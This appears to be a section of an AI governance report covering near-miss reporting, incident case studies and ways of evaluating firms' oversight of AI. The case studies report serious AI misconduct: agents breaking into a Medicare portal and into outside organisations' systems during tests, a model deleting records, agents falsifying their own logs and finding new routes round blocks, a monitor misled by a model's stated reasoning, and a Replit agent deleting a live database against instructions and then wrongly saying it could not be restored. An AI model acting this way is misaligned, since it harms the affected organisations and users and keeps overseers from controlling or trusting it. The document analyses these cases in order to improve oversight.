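### Near misses and why blame hides them

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone intervened. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit with an AI supplier. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR publicly reported both events, called them near misses because they had limited consequences, and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026).

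Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber accidents. Suppose the retailer's agent drafts one reply a week that recommends a recalled product, and clerks catch 49 of every 50. If they report every catch, the retailer learns of the fault in about a week. If they report a tenth of them, it takes about ten weeks on average. If they report none, a customer receives the dangerous advice after about a year on average, and the retailer learns of the fault only when the customer complains.

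Blame especially discourages people from reporting near misses, because near misses are easy to hide. A clerk who deletes a dangerous draft knows that nobody else will read it, but if she reports it, her manager may ask how many similar drafts she approved last month. Accidents are harder to hide, so a firm that punishes mistakes will still hear about its accidents but lose much of its advance warning.

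Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for US pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The retailer could likewise promise not to discipline employees for honest mistakes they report, while still disciplining anyone who deliberately switches off a safeguard.

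A manager may misread the number of incident reports. Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in units whose staff rated their leadership better, probably because nurses there were more willing to report errors. Eight units is a small sample, but a firm that rewards departments for having few reports will probably get fewer reports whether or not it has fewer faults.

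Punishing the person who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June would have done little to prevent the attack. Another employee with the same information and no clear rule might have made the same decision.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had entered a government system before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had noticed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

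Nobody told OpenAI about the Medicare case. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began searching old records for similar behaviour, and its security team had documented the case by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages the government released in November.

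OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia staff opened the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A firm has some reason to check first, since a false report wastes the recipient's time. But the agency had a security weakness that other intruders could use, and it didn't need a full explanation to start repairing the weakness. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better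 to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

The agent had been running without the usual safeguards of a public model, and OpenAI apparently had no check that recognised the intrusion when it happened. The company has been searching its records since then, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is examining why its own systems missed the breach and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents.

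A deployer can also receive such an email. The retailer should publish an address for reports about its agent, have someone check it every day, including weekends, and occasionally send a test message to see how long it takes to reach a person who can act.

### Anthropic's two searches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed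 to speak to by then had noticed anything.

The organisational cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Neither company had checked every possible route to the internet beforehand or monitored the logs closely enough to notice. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That makes sense for a firm that relies on a supplier, because the firm can add its own check without first settling who was at fault.

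Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of others, one of which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company found that set in August while collecting records for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what a model wrote about its beliefs. It also reported that one model had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

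The evidence for one of the more encouraging findings from July also weakened. A research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the session from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic was still right to disclose early. The affected organisations needed to know that someone had entered their systems, and could act on that whatever the model's reasoning had been. A firm can report what happened within days and label its explanation as provisional.

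Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners and added tests based on the incidents, including an exercise that a model can't solve without going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5, whose behaviour had been the most worrying, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulated version, compared with about 30% for two newer models. When Anthropic replayed the first three incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic would not have found this weakness without testing the monitor on the incident.

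### Air Canada's chatbot

Deployers' incidents are often much simpler. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of his ticket's issue date. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't give the reduction after the journey, and Air Canada refused his claim.

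In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another.

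The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's answers accurate. The decision doesn't show that the airline knew about the fault before Moffatt used the chatbot, but the airline did know its own fare policy. The missing control was a regular check of the chatbot's answers against that policy.

Air Canada learned of the mistake from the customer, Moffatt, who sent a screenshot in February 2023, about three months after the conversation. An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still contested the claim for another year. Shortly after the ruling, Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's website, but it is unclear whether the ruling was the reason.

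The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have used prepared answers instead of a modern language model. Neither point helps a deployer much, since a customer who relies on a wrong answer loses the same money either way.

### An agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Replit sells software that writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

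Lemkin discovered the loss quickly because he was using the agent himself, and Replit learned of it from his public posts. When he asked the agent about restoring the data, it said this was impossible. He tried anyway, and the restore worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

Before the incident, Lemkin had complained that the agent overwrote code, invented data and ignored instructions. But the agent still had access to the live database, and the only safeguard was a written instruction not to make changes. The missing control was a technical barrier between the development copy and the live data.

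Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore a project, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Outsiders know about the incident mostly from Lemkin's and Masad's posts, which agree on the main facts. No independent investigator confirmed how the agent came to delete the data.

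### How long each firm took to find out

| Incident | When the system acted | When the firm learned | How it found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | An internal alert, then the victim's records |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | OpenAI's search of old records |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April 2026 | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
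| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August | Collecting records for METR |
| Air Canada | November 2022 | February 2023 | The customer |
| Replit | July 2025 | Within days | The user's public posts |

In each of these cases, the firm's own monitoring failed to identify the harm while it was happening. Harm was detected soonest where somebody was watching the result closely and had a reason to complain. Detection took longest in Anthropic's tests, because the organisations the models were attacking didn't notice and Anthropic didn't know it had to look.

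For every incident, the retailer can record the date the agent acted and the date someone with the authority to stop it found out. If customers keep finding faults before staff do, the retailer needs better monitoring, even if each fault was cheap to fix.

### What incident records miss

A firm can learn only from the failures it detects. Anthropic's larger search found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it would find all the others. A search that independently had a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew about the four cases, so the result is even less informative about unfamiliar ones.

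Counting incidents can also make the most careful firm look the worst. OpenAI and Anthropic have long lists partly because they searched their records. A firm that reports no incidents may have safer systems, or it may not have looked for any. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents systematically.

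The logs can be wrong. METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. A firm should therefore store its logs where the agent can't change them.

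Most of what outsiders know about the organisational causes of incidents comes from the firms themselves. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but it also chose which causes to discuss. METR's investigation couldn't establish how complete OpenAI's account was, because it excluded the company's response and planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR received no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it took care not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. On 28 July, the day before its staff began this work at OpenAI, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the developer's investigation.

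A repair may also fail to prevent the next incident. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the route its agents had used, but by 8 July the agents had found another. In September, after the company had tightened its controls, a research model again gained limited internet access. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the one in July.

A repair that removes a whole kind of failure, such as separating live data from development data, should last longer than one that blocks a single example. Someone who didn't design the repair should then try to get past it. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood researcher tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. The retailer could run a smaller test by giving a clerk who didn't work on the recall repair an afternoon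 to try to make the agent recommend a recalled heater.

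## Judging whether a firm's governance works

When a board member, auditor or regulator asks how the retailer governs its AI, the retailer will probably hand over its AI policy, the inventory, the review committee's minutes and the one-page procedure for stopping the refund agent. A consultant could write all of these in two weeks without giving anyone at the retailer more control over the agent. The person asking therefore needs evidence that is hard to produce unless the controls work.

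### Five demands for a single day

| Demand | What success shows | What failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produce the full record for a system chosen at random | Staff keep records of ordinary systems as well as the ones they like to present | The firm doesn't know what it runs, or the system has changed since someone wrote the record |
| Show a use that the firm refused or withdrew | A reviewer can say no to a colleague | Approval is automatic, or staff keep difficult proposals away from the reviewer |
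| Stop a system in a rehearsal | The people on duty have the authority and the means | The written procedure doesn't match the software or the staffing |
| Trace one decision from the log to the owner | The firm can explain an outcome, and someone can change what caused it | The logs have gaps, or the owner is only a name on a form |
| Compare a past forecast with what happened | The firm's tests are some guide to real use | The tests mislead, or nobody made a forecast that could turn out wrong |

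The visitor should choose the examples herself. She should start from supplier invoices or the list of accounts that don't belong to a person, because the inventory can't lead her to a system that is missing from it. Deloitte (2026), the consulting and accounting firm, interviewed an AI leader who had discovered there was no clear inventory of the AI tools and models in use. Once she has the record for a system, she can compare it with the live system, for example by checking that the payment software caps refunds at £100.

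Finding one up-to-date record is weak evidence that the others are up to date. Suppose 18 of the retailer's 60 records are out of date. A record picked at random still has a 70% chance of being current, but the chance that five are all current is only about 16%.

A complete lack of refusals is also some reason to doubt that a firm's reviews are serious. If a serious reviewer would refuse one proposal in 20, she would approve 60 in a row only about 5% of the time. But a serious review process may still produce no refusals, because managers may drop their worst ideas before applying and a reviewer may narrow a proposal instead of refusing it. The visitor can therefore accept a narrowed use as evidence that reviews work, such as the removal of the refund agent's access to addresses. The most convincing example is a decision that went against the interests of someone senior, such as one that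 stopped a launch the head of customer service had already promised to the board.

The visitor, rather than the retailer, should choose the shift for the rehearsal. If stopping refunds takes 40 minutes instead of the promised five because the supervisor phones her manager for permission, the retailer has a problem with authority, which new software won't fix.

The visitor can trace a decision by picking a refund from the bank statement and asking staff to find the conversation, the version of the model and instructions, the rule the agent applied and any approval by a clerk. The bank statement is a better starting point than the agent's log, which may be incomplete or, as METR found with some of OpenAI's agents, partly false. She should then ask the owner in private what they last changed about the agent and what would make them switch it off.

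Comparing forecasts with results can reveal problems that routine monitoring misses. Suppose the trial at 5% of traffic found 12 wrongful refunds in 2,000 conversations, and the retailer forecast that the rate would stay near 0.6%. Last month clerks found nine in a random sample of 500, a rate of 1.8%. Nobody acted, because the threshold for action is ten. But if the true rate were still 0.6%, a sample of 500 would contain nine or more wrongful refunds only about 0.4% of the time. Either something has changed since the trial or the trial was a poor guide. The visitor should ask for every forecast the retailer made that year, since staff can easily find one that came true to show.

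A firm that knows these demands in advance will prepare for them, but most of the preparation is updating records, rehearsing how to stop the system and keeping usable logs, which good governance requires anyway. Evidence that the firm refuses some proposed uses is easier to fake, because a manager can propose a use just to have it refused. To check for this, the visitor can ask the person who proposed the use whether she was disappointed by the refusal.

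### What firms say about themselves

Surveys are much weaker evidence than these tests, because respondents are grading their own employer. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The report does not define "mature" beside the figure, so a leader whose company had only a written policy could well have called its governance mature. A later Deloitte article gives examples of what the other companies lack: clear limits on what agents may decide alone, live monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and a record of each agent's full chain of actions.

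The 21% also looks less alarming because only 23% of the companies surveyed used agents at least moderately. A company with one small experiment may not need a mature model yet. The two figures don't show whether the companies that use agents are the ones that govern them. The sample excluded companies without AI in daily use, so the results don't cover late adopters. The results were also more than a year old by December 2026.

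For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March. Of these, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The 78% includes those who were fairly confident. Respondents may also have had very different audits in mind, because there is no single agreed audit of AI governance.

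Among companies still piloting AI, 7% were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. Grant Thornton later restates this as the second group being "10 times more likely to pass", although nobody audited either group. Executives at the fully integrated companies may be more confident because they have built better controls, or because they would find it awkward to admit that they hadn't.

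Grant Thornton also argues that governance improves performance. Its evidence is that 58% of companies that have fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still piloting it. But companies that use more AI should earn more from it whether or not they govern it well.

Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that 46% of leaders chose governance or compliance barriers when asked to name up to three reasons why AI had underperformed. Grant Thornton treats these as failures of governance, but some of the leaders may have meant that the rules hindered their use of AI.

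Even simple figures can change when they are repeated. Recamara reports in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* that 52% of boards had set clear expectations for governing AI. Grant Thornton's own page likewise reports that 48% had not, but elsewhere contradicts this by reporting that fewer than half had.

Optro's most quoted comparison is between the 58% of business leaders who believed their controls were keeping pace with AI and the 18% who had active measures to reduce its risks. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports that the findings come from four surveys between February 2025 and May 2026, so the two figures may describe different people at different times. If the same people did answer both questions, at least 40% of them were confident without having such measures.

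Optro also found that 40% of organisations reported inaccurate AI outputs in the past year. As with incident reports, a firm that reports none may simply not have checked its outputs. Maturity ratings have the same problem, because a firm that has searched for its AI uses knows it has probably missed some, and may rate itself lower than one that never searched.

All three companies sell help with the problem they measured, so they benefit when firms appear unprepared, though this doesn't make their figures false. Deloitte's survey web page, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, also advertises services for building agents. Grant Thornton sells advice, and Optro (2026), formerly called AuditBoard, sells governance software. Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* reports Optro's finding that firms lack staff with AI expertise, then discusses a company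 Optro has bought, whose agents supposedly automate up to 87% of manual control tasks.

The wording of a survey question probably affects the result at least as much as the seller's interest does. In Optro's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025), 25% of more than 400 risk and compliance professionals reported a fully implemented governance programme, whereas 94% of firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards. A board member comparing her firm with others can therefore find a figure to support almost any answer.

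Questions about specific events, such as tests, are more useful. People can still exaggerate, but they have to claim that something happened, and a visitor can ask when. Grant Thornton found that 20% of organisations had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure, and nearly 30% of Optro's respondents had never tested for failures of AI agents.

### A survey that also asked regulators

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is less commercially motivated. The university centre worked with bodies including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, with support from the UK government. It surveyed 628 organisations: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. These organisations also described themselves. Partner bodies helped distribute the survey, so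 the respondents may not represent the whole industry.

The Cambridge survey is especially useful because it asked financial firms, their vendors and their regulators some of the same questions. When asked who is accountable for AI, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors did. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case.

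That disagreement matters because about 52% of the financial firms were already adopting agents, including 23% that had moved beyond pilots. If a bank wants to settle responsibility case by case, it will start arguing with its supplier after its agent makes a bad payment, when it should be stopping the agent. A visitor can check for this by asking the bank and the supplier separately who would act first.

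The survey also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on regulators. Of the regulators surveyed, 48% said a lack of training held back their own use of AI, and 47% named a lack of talent. An examiner who has never worked with an agent will find it easier to check that a policy exists than to judge whether a log is complete.

### What 161 studies found inside firms

Researchers have learned more by talking to the staff who do the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that involved people in industry and examined how they try to make AI fair, explainable, private and safe. The reviewers searched research databases for peer-reviewed work published between 2018 and August 2025, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all 161 papers without using generative AI and sorted the findings into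 themes. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but the review isn't especially favorable to technology companies.

Studies of how firms govern AI show progress. In studies from before about 2022, many developers hadn't thought fairness was relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias often did so after a public embarrassment, or because one enthusiast insisted. Since 2023, more studies have described regular procedures, specialist jobs and internal databases of the failures that users report. At some firms, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

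Barriers to responsible AI work have persisted. More than 120 studies found that staff lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was part of their job. More than 120 reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. More than 100 described tools and guidelines as too general to use in a particular product.

Firms that lack expertise can still produce paperwork that looks thorough. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Similarly, studies in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare found that firms that formally required fairness testing rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it.

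The review can't show which practices prevent harm, because only two of its 161 studies used a controlled experiment. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 people per study. Researchers can learn from interviews that engineers fill in a checklist and think it helps, but to learn whether it does, they have to compare similar projects with and without it.

The count is two partly because the search left out research that tested a tool without involving anyone from industry. That would exclude most laboratory experiments on how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. But those experiments test one person's judgement of one output and don't show whether a committee, an inventory or an approval rule makes a firm safer. Most of the 161 studies concern older systems that classify or predict, so nobody knows how well their findings apply to agents.

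One reason such experiments are rare is that they need large samples. Suppose 10% of AI uses have a serious incident in a year, and independent review would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 uses with review and 430 without, but the retailer has only 60. A regulator or trade body could run the experiment across many firms, perhaps by giving randomly chosen middle-tier uses an extra review. Until somebody does, a firm that adopts a recommended structure relies mostly on plausible reasoning.

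### Whether more rules can mean less control

If firms can produce paperwork without control, stricter rules might only produce more paperwork. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and argues that new rules can reduce a firm's control over its AI. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Authority breaks up as compliance, legal, ethics and security departments each take a share of it.
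- The firm adds committees and policies that look good to outsiders but can't block anything.
- Control moves to suppliers, although the firm stays accountable for the results.
- Approvals multiply until nobody can act quickly.

Critics usually say that such structures are disconnected from the real work and so make little difference. Frimpong goes further and thinks that adding them can make control worse. He expects this mainly where systems are complex, suppliers run much of the technology and the people who oversee AI already lack power.

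The paper offers no data. Frimpong builds the hypothesis from earlier theories of organisations and calls its propositions exploratory. He doesn't claim that every firm has the problem, and he says he isn't arguing against regulation.

Overseers can make a firm slower or safer, and their number matters less than what each may do alone. Suppose five departments oversee a retailer's refund agent, and each independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour. If all five must agree before anyone switches the agent off, the chance that they all answer in time is only 33%. If any one of them may switch it off alone, the chance that at least one answers in time is above 99.9%.

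The argument about suppliers is less convincing. The retailer rents its model because it could never afford to train one, and it would still rent without any regulation. Weak control may also lead to more regulation, since governments tend to write the most rules for the industries whose systems are hardest to control. A comparison that found many rules and little control in banking wouldn't show which caused the other.

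Researchers could test Frimpong's hypothesis by timing rehearsals in which firms stop an agent. They could compare similar firms before and after a new duty starts, including some that the duty doesn't cover. If the regulated firms slowed down more than the others, that would support the hypothesis. In the meantime, his list of warning signs is useful because a visitor can check for unclear veto powers, slow escalation or an inability to override a system's decision.

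There is somewhat better evidence that regulation builds capacity. Deng and colleagues found that staff who wanted money and people for this work often got them by pointing to current or expected laws. Firms set up roles and internal reviews before anyone enforced the rules because they expected to need them. European practitioners were consistently more aware of the issues, and many said they had first learned about them through the EU's data-protection law. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, probably because it had the strongest laws.

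This evidence also comes mostly from what people told researchers. A new job title or budget doesn't prove that anyone can stop a system. Deng and colleagues worry about *symbolic compliance*, in which a firm adopts the committees and documents a law seems to require without changing its decisions. They cite research on American anti-discrimination law, where courts came to treat a company's procedures as evidence of good conduct even if its practices had changed little.

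Regulation probably builds a firm's capacity to govern its AI systems when it requires the firm to demonstrate what it can do, rather than just write an AI policy. For example, if a firm has to show an inspector how long it takes to stop an agent, it will probably make sure that a supervisor can log in and stop it.

### What outside checks add

An outside reviewer can report bad news without worrying about a promotion, and she may spot things employees no longer notice. How useful her review is depends on who decides whether it happens, what she measures and who can edit her report.

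A law can require audits, the approach Illinois's SB 315 takes, so that a firm can't cancel one in a bad year. But a required audit isn't necessarily demanding. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the developer can pass by writing an easy framework. A yearly audit may also describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies instead on voluntary promises that no court can enforce. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could abandon its promise if keeping it hurt its business, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The accord still gives directors and journalists specific questions to ask: who the auditor is, what the auditor examined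 and whether anyone has published the findings.

Evaluators embedded in a developer can see much more than a visiting auditor. They can follow a model from training to release, read internal discussions and notice when no one acts on a warning. METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of embedded evaluation. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring showed that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed.

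Developers control outside evaluators' access, which is why thezvi complains that it is incomplete. Deng and colleagues argue that evaluations a company funds or commissions aren't truly independent, because the company chooses the assessment and sets its terms. Even unpaid evaluators such as METR may soften a conclusion so that developers invite them back. Evaluators who work in a developer's office for a year may also start to adopt the developer's assumptions.

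These checks are mainly aimed at developers. They can show a deployer whether the model it rents has a known weakness, but not whether the retailer's Saturday supervisor can switch off refunds. The retailer will have to pay a reviewer to find that out, and it should make her as independent as it can. The board, rather than the head of customer service, should hire her and fix her fee in advance. She should choose her own samples, arrive unannounced, and send her report to the board before anyone in customer service can edit it.
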